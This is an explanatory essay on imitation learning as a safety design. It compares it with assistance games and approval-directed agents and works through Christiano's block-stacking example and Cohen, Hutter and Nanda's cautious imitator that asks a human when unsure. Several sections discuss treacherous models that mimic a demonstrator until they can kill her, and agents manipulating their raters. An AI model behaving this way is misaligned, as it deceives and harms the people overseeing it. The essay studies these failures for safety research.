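# Imitation learning as a way to keep human values out of an agent's objective

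## Where an agent's values can sit: assistance, approval and imitation

Imitation learning trains a machine by example. People record someone doing a task, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine until its choices resemble the recorded ones. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write down what a good result would be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a person can easily show a robot how to grasp an object, while a formula that rewards good grasping is hard to write. Engineers used the method for self-driving vehicles in the 1980s and have since used it for helicopters, robot arms and game-playing programs.

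Imitation learning is more common than its name suggests. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. He named reinforcement learning, in which training pushes up a numerical reward, as the main exception. He thought that as systems grew, imitation was more likely to stop working than to become dangerous, and that developers would then replace it or add to it. Chatbot developers did add to it. In the usual training method, as described in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a model learns to predict human text, then to reproduce answers that people wrote for it, and finally, in the only stage that uses reinforcement learning, to produce answers that people rate highly.

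An imitator's objective is interesting for AI safety because it doesn't specify what is good, so its designers can't get that specification wrong.

### What the training measures

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *demonstrator* is the human, or the human with tools, whose behaviour serves as the model. The *imitator* is the system that learns to act as the demonstrator would. *Behavioural cloning*, the most widely used method, treats the whole matter as prediction. The algorithm takes n recorded pairs of a situation s and the demonstrator's action a, and adjusts the imitator's policy π to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

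L(π) = −(1/n) · Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Each term is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the demonstrator's action. If that probability is 0.9, the term is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The term does not depend on whether the action turned out well.

The loss has a close relative, the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

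KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) )

Suppose a traveller, Alice, takes the train nine times in ten and otherwise flies, while a poor imitator picks either with probability one half. With Alice as P, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which equals 0.53 bits. With the imitator as P, it is 0.51 nats. The imitator's average loss is 0.69 nats, the sum of the 0.37 and a further 0.33 (figures rounded). The 0.33 comes from Alice's own variability, and no training can remove it. Behavioural cloning therefore reduces the divergence with the demonstrator as P. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) works out this link in general.

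The order matters most when the imitator sometimes does something the human never does. Suppose Alice always goes by train, and her imitator charters a helicopter one time in a hundred. The divergence is only 0.01 nats with Alice first, but it is infinite with the imitator first, because Alice never takes a helicopter. Ke and colleagues illustrate the same asymmetry with demonstrators who steer left or right around a tree. If a learner can represent only one cluster of steering angles, training it in the usual direction makes it cover both sides and the middle, so it often hits the tree. Training it in the other direction makes it settle on one side. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the difference vanishes, since both divergences are zero when the match is exact. Otherwise, the standard loss is rather insensitive to the error a safety engineer would mind most, which is a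 small probability of doing something the human would never do.

### Why leave values out of the objective

The obvious alternative is to write down what Alice wants and build a machine that gets as much of it as possible. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. It also gives the textbook case of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

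Omissions do similar damage. Suppose the booking objective covers price and arrival time but not sleep. A thorough optimizer will find the itinerary with two night buses and a four-hour wait, because it can trade away any amount of sleep to save a few euros. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a version of this. When the things a person cares about compete for resources and the objective rewards only some of them, any optimization that converges leaves the others at their lowest possible level.

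*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how optimizing a flawed score harder can do more harm. A system gives one of three answers, the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the flawed score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the rare, worst answer first. Drawing one answer at random yields an average quality of 0.74. Drawing five and keeping the one with the highest score raises the average to 0.84. With a hundred draws it falls to 0.47, because the rare bad answer has usually turned up by then. A system that always picks the top-scoring answer gets 0.4. A perfect copy of the original system would stay at 0.74, which is worse than picking from five draws but much better than picking from a hundred.

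This pattern occurs only with certain kinds of error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a score is too high by the same amount everywhere, so it still ranks every option correctly and maximizing it does no harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, in its model, a sufficiently capable maximizer brings about catastrophe unless its designers specify the objective in astronomical detail, but that even a crude objective can improve on the status quo if the maximizer's capabilities are suitably limited. The case for taking values out of the objective therefore applies to strong optimizers, and to errors in the parts of the objective that they will exploit.

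### One booking, three designs

Suppose an assistant has to book Alice a trip, including a hotel. Her values can influence what it does in at least three ways, and each fails in a different way.

In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, the assistant maximizes Alice's reward function, so both players receive the same reward. Only Alice knows the function's parameters, and the assistant must infer them from what she does. Her values are therefore part of the objective, as an unknown quantity. This uncertainty is useful because it can give the assistant a reason to ask before acting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Stuart Russell's in which the assistant considers booking an expensive hotel that might be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of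 10. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and otherwise nothing happens. Asking therefore has an expected value of 18, so the assistant asks.

An assistant can misread what a user wants. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a flight-booking assistant that infers preferences from requests. If a user asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is expensive, a system that looks only at the choice may conclude that the user likes expensive flights. An assistance-game agent that became confident of this would then seek out high fares. Neth points out that the advantage of asking the user can also disappear if the assistant sometimes takes a yes for a no. In a variant of Neth's example, the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, so booking outright is worth 40 and asking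 first is worth 40.5. An error rate of about 1.2% is then enough to remove the advantage.

An *approval-directed agent* takes the action that it predicts its overseer, here Alice, would rate highest. Christiano describes the idea, alongside imitation, in an essay on the website Arbital. Alice's values enter the objective through her predicted rating of the next action, so the agent doesn't need a model of her ultimate preferences. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains the advantage of this approach. An agent trained to collect good ratings after it acts could do well by manipulating the rater. If the agent instead chooses between plans by Alice's present opinion of them, the plan "deceive Alice" scores badly because she dislikes it now. But no human can rate the millions of plans that an agent might consider, so a learned stand-in has to do it,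 and Byrnes has no answer yet to what happens when its ratings differ from Alice's.

An imitator does what it predicts Alice would do. Its objective measures only how well its actions match hers, and her values are found only in the record of her behaviour. If it misreads her, it makes a wrong prediction, such as booking an aisle seat when she would have taken the window. It also copies her bad choices, so if she always books too late and overpays, it will too. But its objective contains no quantity that grows as the mistake gets more extreme. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, also by Christiano, describes the appeal of such a "copycat", which "never does anything you wouldn't do". Christiano then withdraws the guarantee, because a machine that cannot match a human exactly must approximate, and the closest match may be a bad one (his example is a robot that stacks blocks).

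Christiano argues that small errors in an agent's model of a person do little harm under either approval or imitation. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that Alice would neither empty her savings for a hotel suite nor approve of an assistant that did. (His own example is killing the user.) Ryan Carey replied that this holds for actions drawn from the range of things humans do, but that an agent searching for the highest-rated action can still choose something extreme that nobody foresaw. The three-answer example above supports Carey's point. The approval-directed agent maximizes a predicted score, and a search over enough actions will find ones that the prediction overrates. An imitator that samples from its prediction does no such search, so the two designs differ more on this point than Christiano's grouping of them suggests.

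A drawback of both approval and imitation, as Christiano concedes, is that the agent has only as much foresight as the user. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much an objective that includes values can add. Their assistants helped build houses in a version of the game Minecraft, where only the builder could see the goal structure, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. A simulated builder needed 245 actions alone, 241 with an assistant that imitated an expert human helper, and 179 with one trained on the assistance game. Human players rated the imitator's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, the assistance-game agent's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0.

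Imitation did poorly in this comparison, but the figures need careful reading. The recordings came from 18 building sessions, only half of which included the expert, whereas the assistance-game agent practised at length in a simulator that rewarded it according to the true goal. No such simulator exists for what Alice wants from a holiday. An imitator that had copied the expert well would presumably have earned close to the expert's 4.0, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to copy someone from little data than of how well imitation could ever do. Errors also accumulate, because a mistake takes an imitator into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it predicts less well and makes further mistakes. In the same study, the best cloned builders had finished 71% of a house after 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people.

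### What an objective leaves open

The comparison so far has concerned objectives, which describe how a system is trained, so we still need to distinguish the training objective from the finished system's computation and from Alice's values. The *training objective* is the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the loss above. The *system's computation* is whatever the trained network does between receiving a situation and producing an action. *Alice's values* are what she cares about, perhaps seeing her sister without spending too much. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system does not fully satisfy its training objective, and that the objective is at best a stand-in for what people wanted. Two networks that make the same predictions about Alice's bookings have the same loss, even if one holds a list of her habits and the other contains something that compares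 itineraries and picks the one that best serves an end.

The second possibility involves planning, which means working through possible courses of action before taking one, estimating where each leads, and choosing by the result. A system is goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour keeps tending towards one outcome when circumstances change. If the train is cancelled, a goal-directed assistant looks for a bus, while one that runs on habit tries to buy the same ticket again. Behaviour alone does not reliably show whether a system is planning. The Minecraft assistant learned using an explicit search through simulated moves, but when Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off after training, the network helped just as well on its own. Researchers call a process inside a trained system that searches through possible actions an *inner planner*, or mesa-optimizer.

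Knowing what someone values is different from being motivated by it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but that nobody wants the robot itself to want coffee. Any good imitator of Alice will need to know what she values, since her preferences help to predict her choices. The Minecraft assistant separates knowing from being motivated. One output of its network estimates which house the human is trying to build, and the search then uses that estimate to score possible moves. Without the scoring, the network would still make the estimate, but the estimate would not affect the assistant's moves. This report uses *value-laden cognition* to mean processing in which something does drive the system's choices, and so works as the system's own goal.

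Leaving values out of the training objective does not by itself determine whether an imitator has goals of its own. Alice, the person being imitated, plans and has goals, and some critics argue that a close enough copy of a planner must be a planner too. Others think the danger is overstated. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could threaten human extinction. The two camps disagree about whether a system can learn to do what a person with goals would do, in situations that person never faced, without acquiring goals that drive its behavior.

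## A machine that simply does what its user would do

A machine may be unable to copy a planner faithfully, whether or not a faithful copy would have goals of its own. Christiano gave up on the copycat for this reason in the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, after answering several objections he thought less serious.

### The user at the controls

A booking assistant doesn't have Alice's body or family, so it is not obvious what she "would do in its place". Christiano resolves this by imagining that she operates the machine by remote control. She pursues her own interests as usual, but only through the machine's outputs. If the assistant can only send messages and fill in forms, she is limited to the same actions, and the copycat predicts which messages she would send.

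Alice may know things that the machine does not. Christiano expects that the copycat can still predict her behaviour from whatever sensor readings it has. It can, but its actions may not suit circumstances that only she can observe. Suppose Alice takes a taxi to the station when it rains, which is three days in ten, and otherwise walks. A copycat with no weather data will order a taxi at random on three days in ten. It takes only actions that she sometimes takes, but on about one day in five it has her walk in the rain, which she never does.

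The user may also be bad at the task. For example, control software already moves robot arms better than a person can by hand. Christiano proposes imitating a human who has an AI's help. Another objection is that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve the problems that the person is solving. Christiano replies that a predictor may use any tool, including a planning algorithm, which can help predict which plan a human will follow. An imitator built this way would contain a planner by design.

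In return, we get a safety argument that is easy to follow. The copycat will not plot to take over the world unless Alice would do so if she were controlling it, and nobody has to list the possible catastrophes in advance.

### The robot that learns to drop blocks

The argument assumes that the copy is exact. In Christiano's example, a human stacking blocks succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failure.

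Let s be the probability that the robot stacks slowly, so that it drops the blocks with probability 1 − s. With the robot first, the KL divergence is

KL(robot‖human) = s · log(s/0) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/0.05)

The zero is there because the human never takes 10 seconds. The first term is infinite for any s above zero. If s is zero, that term vanishes and leaves log 20, or about 3.0 nats. By this measure, the robot's best possible imitation is to drop the blocks every time.

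With the human first, the divergence is

KL(human‖robot) = 0.95 · log(0.95/0) + 0.05 · log(0.05/(1 − s))

This divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never stacks the blocks in 3 seconds. Behavioural cloning minimizes the divergence in this direction, so its loss is the same for a careful robot as for one that wrecks every tower. To avoid the infinite loss, an engineer might discard the recordings that the robot cannot reproduce. Only the recordings of dropped blocks would remain, and the robot would learn to drop the blocks.

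Christiano adds that a robot that always fails is the most likely to do the same thing as the human, and also the hardest to tell apart from the human. The table compares three robots on these measures. In the fourth row, a judge watches one attempt, which is equally likely to be the human's or the robot's, and guesses whose it was.

| Measure | Always drops | Always stacks slowly | Stacks slowly 95%, drops 5% |
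|---|---|---|---|
| KL(robot‖human), nats | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
| KL(human‖robot), nats | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Chance that both do the same thing | 5% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 97.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| KL(robot‖human), counting only whether the tower stands | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The results in the judge's row are slightly better for the robot than Christiano suggests, because a robot that usually stacks the blocks slowly can tie with one that always fails. But the slow robot ties only because it drops the blocks as often as the human does, and a robot that never drops them is the easiest for the judge to spot.

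The example also works without the infinities. Suppose the human takes 10 seconds once in a thousand attempts. The robot that minimizes KL(robot‖human) then stacks slowly 2% of the time and drops the blocks 98% of the time, in proportion to how often the human does each. People want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the human rarely or never does. Christiano concludes that we shouldn't even want a guarantee that the machine will only do what its user would do.

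### Where a preference for stacking could come from

The simplest repair is to have the human demonstrate with the robot's own arm. If the robot is meant to do what its user would do by remote control, it should have been copying these demonstrations from the start. A person steering the slow arm also needs 10 seconds, so the robot can match her. The training objective still contains no statement of what is good. But the arm may not be the only limit, because the person at the controls still uses her own eyes and judgement. The network that learns from her may be too small, or trained on too little data, to reproduce the corrections that keep a tower upright. If it can learn to knock the tower over but not to steady it, the problem returns.

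Roboticists often prefer to record people using their own hands, which is easier for the people but yields motions that the robot can't make. One response is to give those recordings less weight. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without breaking a speed limit. Half of the 20 demonstrations were too fast for it. A standard imitator reached the goal in 15% of trials, while an imitator that gave little weight to motions unlike any it had managed itself reached it in 90%. The weighting depends only on what the learner can do, so it doesn't reintroduce an objective. It succeeded because the other ten demonstrations showed the same path at a feasible speed. In Christiano's example, every success is too fast for the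 learner, so the same weighting would leave only the failures.

The missing demonstrations have to come from someone who knows that a slow stack is better than a collapse. Christiano's follow-up, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, has the demonstrator provide them. It describes a game between a human called Hugh, a learner called Arthur and an evaluator called Eva. Eva is a second AI system that looks at finished work and guesses whether Hugh or Arthur produced it. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while always completing the task. With the blocks, Hugh soon finds that Eva can identify him by his speed, so he slows down to 10 seconds. Arthur can match that, and Eva's guesses are then no better than chance.

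The game can teach Arthur only what lies in the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the game can't teach Arthur to move at all. Hugh also has to understand what lets Eva tell him apart from Arthur. A companion post, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. Eva may learn that star collectors are human. The learner then chases stars and ends up with few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. The remedy is for the human to notice this, stop collecting stars and let Eva learn a new rule.

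Christiano stresses that only Hugh, when he decides how to do the task, optimizes for an effect on the world in this arrangement. That is true of what the training measures, but Arthur still maximizes a learned score, Eva's verdict. A strong enough search could find outputs that pass for human but that no human would produce. Christiano's caution that Eva and Arthur must stay roughly equal in strength points to the same weakness.

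Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, tested something close to meeting halfway, with a model of the robot's movements in Eva's place. Fifteen people demonstrated two tasks with a hand-held gripper. They learned which parts of a motion the robot could not follow from a screen afterwards, from vibrations in the handle as they moved, or from both. Robots trained on demonstrations recorded without feedback never inserted a peg and traced a circle in 26.7% of trials. With both kinds of feedback, they inserted the peg in 90% of trials and traced the circle in 88%. All the participants recorded without feedback first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The method also filtered out infeasible motions, but with a full set of recordings the filter added almost nothing, so the improvement came mainly from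 people changing how they moved.

Another option is to compare outcomes instead of actions. If the measure counts only whether the tower stands, the ranking of the robots reverses, as the last row of the table shows. Constant failure still scores 3.0 nats, while a robot that stacks slowly and drops 5% is a perfect match. But whoever chooses this measure has decided that the tower matters and the time taken does not, which is a small value judgement. Like the booking objective that left out sleep, it may omit something important. Designers who go further and infer a reward function from her behaviour for the machine to maximize have brought back a complete objective.

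Christiano's other suggestion is a rater who scores how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. A slow stack might score nine out of ten and a collapsed one might score one. This turns the imitator into an approval-directed agent whose overseer answers a narrow question, which helps because the human's own behaviour remains the standard. But the machine again searches for the action with the highest predicted score, so it may choose one that the prediction overrates. Christiano called returning to maximization sensible and the only response that anyone really understood at the time, but he still hoped to repair direct imitation.

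### One good answer or a copy of all of them

Language model developers face a version of this choice. When they train a model on answers that people wrote, the standard loss rewards it for matching the full distribution of those answers, including their wording. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that users usually need only one good answer. A mathematics problem, for example, can have millions of correct solutions that differ in phrasing.

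In Joshi and colleagues' model, the learner sees questions, each paired with one correct answer, but never learns what makes an answer correct. It has a list of candidate rules, one of which is true. They show that fitting the demonstrations as closely as possible can fail even with two rules. Suppose that one rule accepts only the answer 0, the other accepts both 0 and 1, and the first is true. Every demonstration is then 0, which fits both rules. The best-fitting policy answers 0 on the demonstrated questions but may wrongly answer 1 on new ones, because nothing in the demonstrations counts against that.

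Their own method starts each rule with a weight of 1 and gives the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight. After each demonstration, it discards the rules that reject the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of any rule that accepts that answer but rejects the learner's. The total weight never grows, and each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so with N rules the number of mistakes M satisfies 2^M ≤ N. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however many possible answers there are. In the example with two rules, both accept 0, so the learner answers 0 from the start.

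This is a real alternative to cloning, but the list of rules partly states what is good. Suppose the list for the blocks contains "the tower stands" and "the tower stands within five seconds". Every successful human demonstration satisfies both, so the successes can't show which rule is correct. The robot can only stack the blocks slowly, which satisfies the first rule, or end up with a collapse, which satisfies neither. A vote between the rules would favour the slow stack because whoever wrote the list left out any rule that approves of collapses.

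The method just described assumes a demonstrator who is always right, but humans make mistakes. For an imperfect demonstrator, Joshi and colleagues change the weights more gently and guarantee an error rate of at most 1.41 times the demonstrator's, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. With enough data, a learner copying someone who errs 5% of the time would therefore err at most about 7% of the time. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, study how many demonstrations a learner needs to do as well as an imperfect demonstrator, to within a margin ε. A learner that gives one answer can need a number proportional to 1/ε², while one that gives two and is scored on the better needs a number proportional to 1/ε. For a margin of one percentage point, 1/ε² is 10,000 and 1/ε is 100. When a demonstrator favours the right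 answer only slightly, a single-answer learner needs many examples to identify it, whereas a two-answer learner can offer both candidates. An assistant that shows Alice two itineraries can use this advantage, but a copycat that acts on her behalf can't, because it has to pick one.

### What the copycat inherits

A successful imitation copies the human's faults too. A robot that matched the human exactly would drop the blocks 5% of the time, and one that never dropped them would count as a slightly worse imitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, notes that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as that demonstrator. Imitation can therefore teach only what people can demonstrate, which excludes skills they can judge but not perform. Someone who recognizes a fine translation but can't produce one has no example to give the model.

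The copycat picks up its user's bad motives in the same way. The safety argument is only that the copycat won't do something terrible unless its user would, so an embezzler's copycat embezzles. This can happen even if the record contains no wrongdoing. Suppose Alice files honest expense claims only because her employer audits them. Without audits she would pad them, so a copycat that accurately predicts and imitates her would then pad them too, and it would be working as designed. The remote-control reading makes such cases more likely, because the machine may have powers that Alice never had, such as access to a thousand colleagues' accounts, and her past behaviour is poor evidence of how she would use them.

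## An imitator that asks the human when it is unsure

An imitator's errors accumulate because one mistake can put it in a situation its recordings don't cover. Suppose Alice always leaves two hours between trains, but her assistant books a ten-minute connection and she misses it. The recordings have no example of what she does when stranded, so the assistant's next action is close to a guess.

### How one mistake leads to more

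Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how badly an imitator's mistakes can compound. Suppose an imitator errs with probability e at each step in situations from the demonstrator's own runs, and a task lasts T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the imitator would make about T·e of them. In the worst case, the first mistake spoils every step after it. It can happen at any of the T steps and spoil up to T of them, so the expected number of wrong steps can approach T²·e. In a 100-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per task. If the first mistake spoils everything that follows, an average of 4.9 steps go wrong, and the T²·e bound is 10.

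The classical remedy, used by an algorithm called DAgger, is to let the imitator act and have the demonstrator mark what she would have done at each step. DAgger's loss grows in proportion to T, provided that the demonstrator could recover from a bad step with little extra loss.

In 2024, Foster and colleagues analysed whole runs instead of single steps, using the probability that the imitator's choice differs from the demonstrator's anywhere in a run. Until the first difference, both have passed through the same situations, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. Recordings of the demonstrator are therefore enough to estimate it, and the expected loss is at most this probability times the total reward at stake. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, plain cloning with the logarithmic loss needs a number of recordings proportional to T,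 where the older analysis gave T². This holds when one shared set of parameters governs every step, as in a language model. For demonstrators whose choices vary, they proved that the number can still grow as T², and that consulting the demonstrator does not help in the worst case. People's choices do vary, so an imitator of people gets only part of the improvement.

All these results assume that the learner can restart the task many times. The assumption fails for a driving program that has only one car and can't replace it after a crash.

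### Acting only where the plausible models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator for an environment that never resets. The imitator learns while it acts and leaves some decisions to the demonstrator.

The design starts from a *Bayesian imitator*, which holds a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model π gives a probability for every action, given everything that has happened so far, and has a prior weight w(π). The weights sum to 1. In principle the list could include every program that runs within some time limit, with more weight on shorter programs. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the models' predictions, while the cautious version goes through four steps each time it has to act:

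1. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities that the model gave to the demonstrator's past choices, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The imitator's own choices don't count, because they carry no information about her.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designers choose the small number α, and at most 1/α models survive. These form the top set.
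3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives.
4. It acts according to these probabilities, which usually sum to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

In symbols, where M is the top set and θ is the probability of asking:

p(a) = min π(a | history), over all π in M

θ = 1 − Σ p(a)

Suppose the list has three models of how Alice travels, and α is 0.05, so that all three survive.

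| | Weight | Train | Scheduled flight | Chartered helicopter | Asks Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | – |
| Averaging imitator | – | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Cautious imitator | – | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The averaging imitator charters a helicopter one time in 25, and it does so only because of model 3, which has a tenth of the weight. The cautious imitator never charters one on its own, because the other two models give that action zero probability. Model 3 can only make the cautious imitator ask the human more often.

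If model 1 describes Alice exactly, the imitator books a flight on its own 10% of the time. It also asks her 40% of the time, and she chooses to fly in 10% of those cases, which adds 4%. The total is 14%, or 1.4 times her own rate. In general, as long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as Alice to take any given action. The safety results depend on this bound.

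### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator and A the number of possible actions. The first theorem limits how much the imitator asks over an unending run:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must fall towards zero, though the total number of questions may still be infinite. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and never stop asking.

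The second theorem concerns the top set:

P(the true model is always in the top set) ≥ 1 − α/w

If α is a hundred times smaller than w, the probability is at least 99%. But the designers don't know w, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating it.

In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 online post announcing the work, a reader worked out what can happen when α is too large. Imagine ten billion models of equal weight. One is correct, and each of the others is a planner with some goal of its own that predicts the demonstrator perfectly until there is a chance to kill her. With α at 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 models survive the ranking, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If it is not, the surviving models all make the same prediction when the chance comes, and the imitator kills her without asking. With α below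 10⁻¹⁰, all the models survive, the true one's prediction differs from the others, and the imitator asks.

Two further theorems compare a whole run under the imitator with a run under the demonstrator. Both assume that neither the demonstrator nor the rest of the world reacts to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action. One theorem bounds KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), given that the true model stays in the top set. The bound grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average per step shrinks to zero. Ordinary cloning reduces KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) instead.

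The other theorem covers any bad event. Let p be the probability that it happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let q be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set, and let S be the right-hand side of the first theorem. Then:

q ≤ t²S / [ log(t²S / 27p) − 3 · log log(1 + t^(2/3) S^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)) ]³

As p approaches zero, so does q. Nobody has to list the bad events or say how bad each one is, so the guarantee requires no statement of values. But the bound falls very slowly. Even when p is small enough to dominate the logarithm, squaring it shrinks the bound only by a factor of about eight.

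### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation. A travel agent has three fussy clients and, on request, sends the restaurant team a list of four yes-or-no features: many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model of the agent specifies all twelve probabilities, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 models, one of which is correct. The imitator can send any of the 16 combinations of features or do nothing, which gives it 17 possible actions.

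A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. So a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after the first recommended restaurant that lacks one.

With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the human about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients make requests on about three steps in eight, so it asked about roughly 4% of requests. After 1,000 steps in one run, the models in the top set gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 for one combination of features for the second client. The imitator used 0.11, which was more cautious than the best-supported model's 0.22.

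The theorems allow far worse results. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubed asking probabilities is

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰

The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking can't exceed the expected number of questions, which was about 487 over the run, because no probability exceeds 1. Even an imitator that asked at every step would satisfy the bound for 10⁵⁰ steps.

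The theorem on bad events is just as loose here. Over 32,768 steps, it gives a limit below 1 only if p is less than about e^(−6×10¹⁹). Every sequence of recommendations the agent could send is far more likely than that, so the theorem rules out only what the agent would never do, such as denying a Michelin star to the client who always wants one. The second theorem is more informative. It shows that the chance of the true model ever leaving the top set is at most about five in a billion.

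The good performance is thus a result only for this simulation, which favoured the method because the list contained the true model and no treacherous ones. The bound is loose partly because of the α⁻³ in the first theorem. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w, and doubling the number of equally weighted models multiplies it by about 16. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better proof exists. They suggest having the demonstrator make every decision for an initial period, which would usually give the true model much more weight before the imitator starts to act.

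### How many questions would it need?

The title of Cohen's post refers to inner alignment, the problem of making sure a trained system doesn't pursue a goal different from its training objective. Cohen argued that the method limits what an inner planner could achieve. The discussion below the post was mostly about *treacherous* models, which predict the human correctly until a well-chosen moment and then predict something harmful. Some researchers think a list of all short programs would include such models, because some of the programs would simulate beings who want to influence the predictor.

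Christiano gave an example in which the imitator has to ask many questions. Suppose N models have equal weight and N decisions could each be catastrophic. In all but one decision, a single wrong model disagrees with the others, and the majority is right. In the remaining decision, all the wrong models favour the same catastrophic action and only the true model disagrees. The models split N − 1 to one every time, so the imitator has to ask every time. Since w is 1/N, the number of questions is proportional to 1/w.

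Cohen accepted the conclusion and added that the proved bound was worse. For comparison, an ordinary Bayesian predictor's total error grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true model. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that logarithm is 100 bits, whereas 1/w is about 10³⁰. Christiano thought the true model of a person would probably have a prior weight below 2^(−10¹⁴).

Cohen replied that the example did not describe the early stages realistically. Most wrong models make mistakes about ordinary things, so the first questions would each eliminate a large share of them. Only models that predict the human well would remain, and the number of further questions would depend on the ratio of treacherous to correct models.

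Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, sketched an algorithm in which the number of questions to the human depends on this ratio. It assumes that the human always makes the same choice in the same situation, that there are only two actions, and that the treacherous models have a combined prior weight of at most m. The algorithm adds up the prior weights of the models that have made no mistakes so far and predict action 0, and does the same for action 1. It takes the action with the larger total if the lead is more than m or if no model predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks the human. A lead of more than m means that the honest models would have chosen the same action without the treacherous ones.

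While the surviving models have a total weight well above m, each question removes about half of it, so this phase takes about log₂(1/m) questions. After that, each question removes at least one model. The algorithm discards models with less prior weight than w from the start, so at most about m/w are left to remove. The total is roughly

log₂(1/m) + m/w

If m is 10⁻⁶ and w is 10⁻⁸, this comes to about 120 questions, compared with 100 million for 1/w.

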